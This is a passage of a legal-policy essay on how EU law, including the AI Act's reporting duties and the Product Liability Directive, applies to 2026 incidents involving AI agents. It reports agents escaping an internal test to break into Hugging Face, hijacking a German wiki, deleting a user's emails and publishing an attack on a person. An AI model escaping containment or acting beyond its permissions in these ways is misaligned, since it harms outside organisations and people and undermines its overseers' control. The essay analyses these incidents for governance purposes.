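Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its drafters were thinking of a laboratory that chooses to test its product in the real world. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in an isolated test, but they attacked a real company from there.

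The think tank cep asks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* whether this is a regulatory gap by design, since the model was unreleased and the test internal. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, disagrees. He told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out and starts operating in the real world. His reading has better consequences. If only deliberate tests counted as "testing in real-world conditions", a developer whose badly isolated agent got out would keep the exclusion, while one that arranged a supervised trial with a willing partner would lose it. But cep's reading is closer to the Act's wording, because the phrase usually means planned testing.

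A second dispute concerns models that a company uses for its own work and never sells. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the Act covers some internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house, and considers the question especially important for AI that helps build its successors.

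The Commission told MLex that internal use might amount to placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this isn't enough for legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exclusion is as broad as some fear. He thinks the risk begins when the technology exists, which may be well before the public can use it.

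A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe seems essential to providing that product, so Andrš's warning should worry any laboratory that works this way. A research prototype run only on tests is harder to bring within the Act. Location also matters, because the Act covers models placed on the EU's market. If a company in San Francisco trains a model, uses it there and never offers it to anyone, a European regulator would have to explain what connects the model to Europe. Harm to a European company is an obvious connection in ordinary language, but the definition of "placing on the market" doesn't mention harm.

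### Which incidents a company must report

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this duty from Article 55(1)(c). The Act lists four kinds of harm that make an incident serious, and the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, adds deadlines and one more category:

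| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems will have 15, 10 or 2 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). The European threshold is much lower than California's because serious harm to property is enough, even if the damage is below a billion dollars. It is also vaguer, and DLA Piper (2025) reports wide criticism from industry that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined.

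*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (October 2026), concludes that OpenAI had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Two facts support the conclusion that OpenAI had to report. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, so OpenAI was plainly the provider of a model covered by Article 55. The damage to Hugging Face's systems could also well count as serious harm to property. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident.

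A later incident might have neither feature. If the unreleased research model had run all the agents in the attack, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 didn't apply, though the danger to Hugging Face would have been much the same. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) makes this point about the model that did most of the work. Agents might also break in, look around and leave, which would show that their developer can't contain them but might not count as a serious incident.

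OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the threshold is uncertain. It filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It had not filed one about the RubyGems incident when Euractiv asked the Commission in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the public can't see them, and the company makes the first judgment in each case.

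Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise American state laws for requiring a report only after developers have established difficult facts that the reports are supposed to bring to light. The criticism applies to Europe in a milder form. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including surprising behaviour by unreleased models, and allow more time for cases that aren't urgent. Developers would file more reports that lead nowhere, but a cautious company loses little by filing one because, as act legal notes, the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

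Data protection law has no comparable gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a breach of personal data is reportable whether or not a human attacker caused it. The organisation that held the data must report the breach, normally within 72 hours. If a developer's AI agents break into another organisation's systems, the victim may therefore have three days to report while the developer has five, or no deadline.

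### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and MLex counts more than 30 recipients. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies, among other things, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

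California's Attorney General says OpenAI failed to answer these questions for him. The AI Office has stronger powers to get answers. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts and to request access to the model, including its source code. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and intends to use its formal powers when those dialogues fall short.

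Under Article 93 the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it may fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of $1.5 billion. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and a member of Ireland's AI advisory council, was therefore slightly too pessimistic when he told MLex that the Office can't keep a model off the European market and can do no more than impose fines. But he is right that a recall achieves little once people can download a model. A recall also does nothing about a model that was never on the market.

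### When software is a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The old rules, which date from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Article 4 of the new Directive includes software in its definition of a product, and a recital treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

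A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The accompanying recital applies more directly to open-ended AI, although it doesn't use the term. It provides that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The EU's legislators took the view that a maker who chooses to sell such a machine should pay for the unexpected harm it causes, whereas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be liable for a learning machine that its maker couldn't predict.

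The release date now matters less. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Under Article 11, this defence fails if the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update and the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it doesn't. Since nearly every firm that sells an agent can update it, the developer of an agent like SE-Agent couldn't excuse itself by proving that the agent was safe when released.

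A customer can take over this liability by substantially modifying the product outside the manufacturer's control and then putting it back on the market or into service (Article 8). Under one of the Directive's recitals, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning also counts as newly released at the time of the change. Together with the rule on control, this makes the software firm in the recruitment example a fairly clear defendant if its agent causes a type of damage that the Directive covers, regardless of who counts as the agent's provider under the AI Act.

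Manufacturers still aren't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, up to the moment they gave up control of the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of open-ended AI will certainly try this defence. They might say that nobody could have predicted a particular tool or habit. The defence should usually fail, because the relevant defect is the agent's ability to develop dangerous behaviour unchecked, and researchers have published plenty of evidence of that. It has a better chance when the type of harm is new, as it was in the first organised attack by a group of agents. Member states may exclude the defence for certain products.

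### Proving a defect in a system that has changed

Even the best methods for tracing an agent's failure often pick the wrong step, so a family with a damaged house can hardly be expected to do better. The Directive gives them some help. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds (Article 9). Article 10 then requires courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

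| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | That the defect caused it |
| The technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

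The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these. The last row matters most for a self-modifying agent. Suppose an expert compares restored copies of the agent and finds that a rewritten tool probably caused the damage, but can't rule out a random error by the model. That evidence may now be enough, though it might not have been before.

Disclosure is limited because a company can only hand over what it has. A developer that keeps no earlier versions of its agent has little to disclose and may be tempted to keep it that way. The AI Act largely closes this loophole for high-risk systems by requiring logs. A system without them breaks a mandatory rule, which could lead a court to presume a defect. No such duty applies to the refund agent or most personal assistants, so claimants would have to persuade the court that the missing records made proof excessively difficult.

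The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2). This exclusion protects volunteers, who couldn't afford to compensate everyone harmed by faults in code they give away. It probably covers OpenClaw, which a non-profit foundation develops. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, so a buyer can normally claim against that company. A person who assembles their own agent from free parts may have no one to claim against except the company that sold them access to the model, and then only if the model was defective.

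### A claim for €90,000

Suppose a family buys a heating system with an agent that learns to save energy. A heating company sells the system under its own name, but it bought the agent from a developer and the temperature sensor software from another firm. During a cold week, while the family is away, the agent writes itself a rule to turn the heating off when the house is empty. The sensor software has a fault and reports 12°C when the real temperature is below zero. The pipes burst, and the water does €90,000 of damage to the house and the family's belongings.

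The heating company is liable as the manufacturer of the whole product, and the other two as manufacturers of defective components. Under Article 12 they are jointly and severally liable, so the family can claim the full €90,000 from any one of them without knowing whether the rule or the sensor fault mattered more. The family sues the heating company, which pays.

The heating company can then seek contributions from the other two (Article 14). The Directive leaves the shares to national law. Assume that a court would assign 20% to the heating company and 40% each to the developer and the sensor firm, or €18,000, €36,000 and €36,000. The sensor firm is insolvent and pays nothing. Who bears its €36,000 also depends on national law:

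| Rule | Family receives | Heating company bears | Agent's developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability; whoever paid the family bears the missing share | €90,000 | €54,000 | €36,000 |
| Joint and several liability; the solvent firms split the missing share in proportion to their own | €90,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| No joint liability; each firm owes only its own share | €54,000 | €18,000 | €36,000 |

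German law, for example, generally follows the second rule. Of the two solvent firms, the heating company has a 20% share and the developer 40%, so the heating company covers one-third of the missing sum, €12,000, and the developer covers two-thirds, €24,000.

Under the first rule, the heating company bears 60% of the loss although its share of responsibility is only 20%. Somebody has to bear the sensor firm's share, and the heating company chose that firm, could have checked its finances and could have required it to insure itself. The family probably didn't know the sensor firm existed. Joint liability also gives the company that assembles a product a reason to choose careful suppliers, which matters when an agent combines parts from many suppliers.

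The problem of many hands therefore matters much less to the injured person. Formulas for dividing responsibility become useful only after that person has been paid, when companies with lawyers and access to the logs argue over how much each contributed to the harm. If they can't agree on which step was decisive, only the companies lose money from the delay.

A manufacturer can agree to give up its right to recover money from a software supplier that was a small enterprise, with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover, when it released the software. If the agent's developer had such an agreement, the heating company would bear all €90,000. The family could still sue the developer directly, because the agreement binds only the two companies. The rule helps start-ups sell to large companies, but it weakens the incentive for the firm that knows most about the agent to make it safe.

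If all three firms were insolvent, the family might get nothing. Article 8 allows member states to use a compensation fund in such cases but doesn't oblige them to set one up. The Directive also doesn't require manufacturers to have insurance.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

The heating claim succeeds because private people suffered damage to private property. Most of the harm that agents have done so far is different. If similar losses happened in the EU under the new rules, the Directive would cover few of them:

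| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The furniture shop's supplier goes unpaid | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Summer Yue's agent deletes her emails | Only emails she didn't use for work, and only if a commercial supplier is liable |
| An agent publishes an attack on Scott Shambaugh | Not for damage to his reputation, though a medically recognised psychological injury could count |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, because only natural persons can claim |

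People with claims outside the Directive usually have to prove under national law that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. Courts would have presumed the causal link if a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did. They could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Individuals and businesses could have used these rules against both developers and deployers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the member states and Parliament.

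The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Uuk named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. They worry that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when large companies run experiments that harm them. The Hugging Face incident is a good example, because the Product Liability Directive gives a hacked company no claim. The Directive also covers products that are on the market or in service, which an internal prototype may never be.

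On the other side, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may be enough to prevent harm if the AI Office uses its powers. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about compensation, because fines under the Act go to public budgets, not to victims.

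There are stronger arguments against a new law. The Product Liability Directive is only now taking effect, and legislators could wait to see which claims fail. National courts can also adapt older rules, as the German court did when it held Google liable for its AI summaries. And a company selling an agent across Europe already has to follow the AI Act, data protection law and 27 national versions of the Directive.

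The withdrawn proposal would also have helped claimants less than its supporters suggest, because they would still have had to prove a breach of duty before the court presumed anything else. Hugging Face could probably do that after OpenAI published its report on the warning signs, but the unpaid supplier could not, since asking customers for ratings and testing an agent on release day are both normal practice. A narrower replacement might work better. It could make whoever runs an agent liable, without proof of fault, when the agent enters somebody else's computer system without permission, whether the agent is a product or an experiment. This would compensate a company in Hugging Face's position, and a court could apply the rule without deciding what each party should have foreseen. It wouldn't help the supplier, whose loss came from an agent doing something its owner had allowed.
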